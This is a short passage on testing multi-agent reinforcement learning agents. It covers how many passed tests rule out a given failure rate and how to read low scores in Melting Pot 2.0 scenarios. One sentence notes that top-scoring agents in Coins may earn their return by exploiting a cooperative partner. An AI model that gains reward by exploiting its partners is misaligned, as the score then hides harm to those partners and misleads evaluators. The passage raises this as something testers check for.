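Gaps in a test suite matter much less when an agent fails than when it passes, because repeated failure with one reasonable partner is enough to show that the agent does not do well with every partner. An agent that fails in one situation in ten will, on average, first fail on the tenth test. Ruling out weaknesses takes far more evidence. A tester needs 299 independent tests, all passed, to show at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%.

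A low score does not always indicate a flaw in the agent. In eleven *Melting Pot 2.0* scenarios, even the exploiters did no better than a random agent, so a low score there may only mean that the task is hard to learn. A tester should repeat the scenario to rule out bad luck and find another agent that does better with the same bots. The tester should also check how the better agent got its return, since it may have exploited a cooperative partner, as the best-scoring agents can in Coins.
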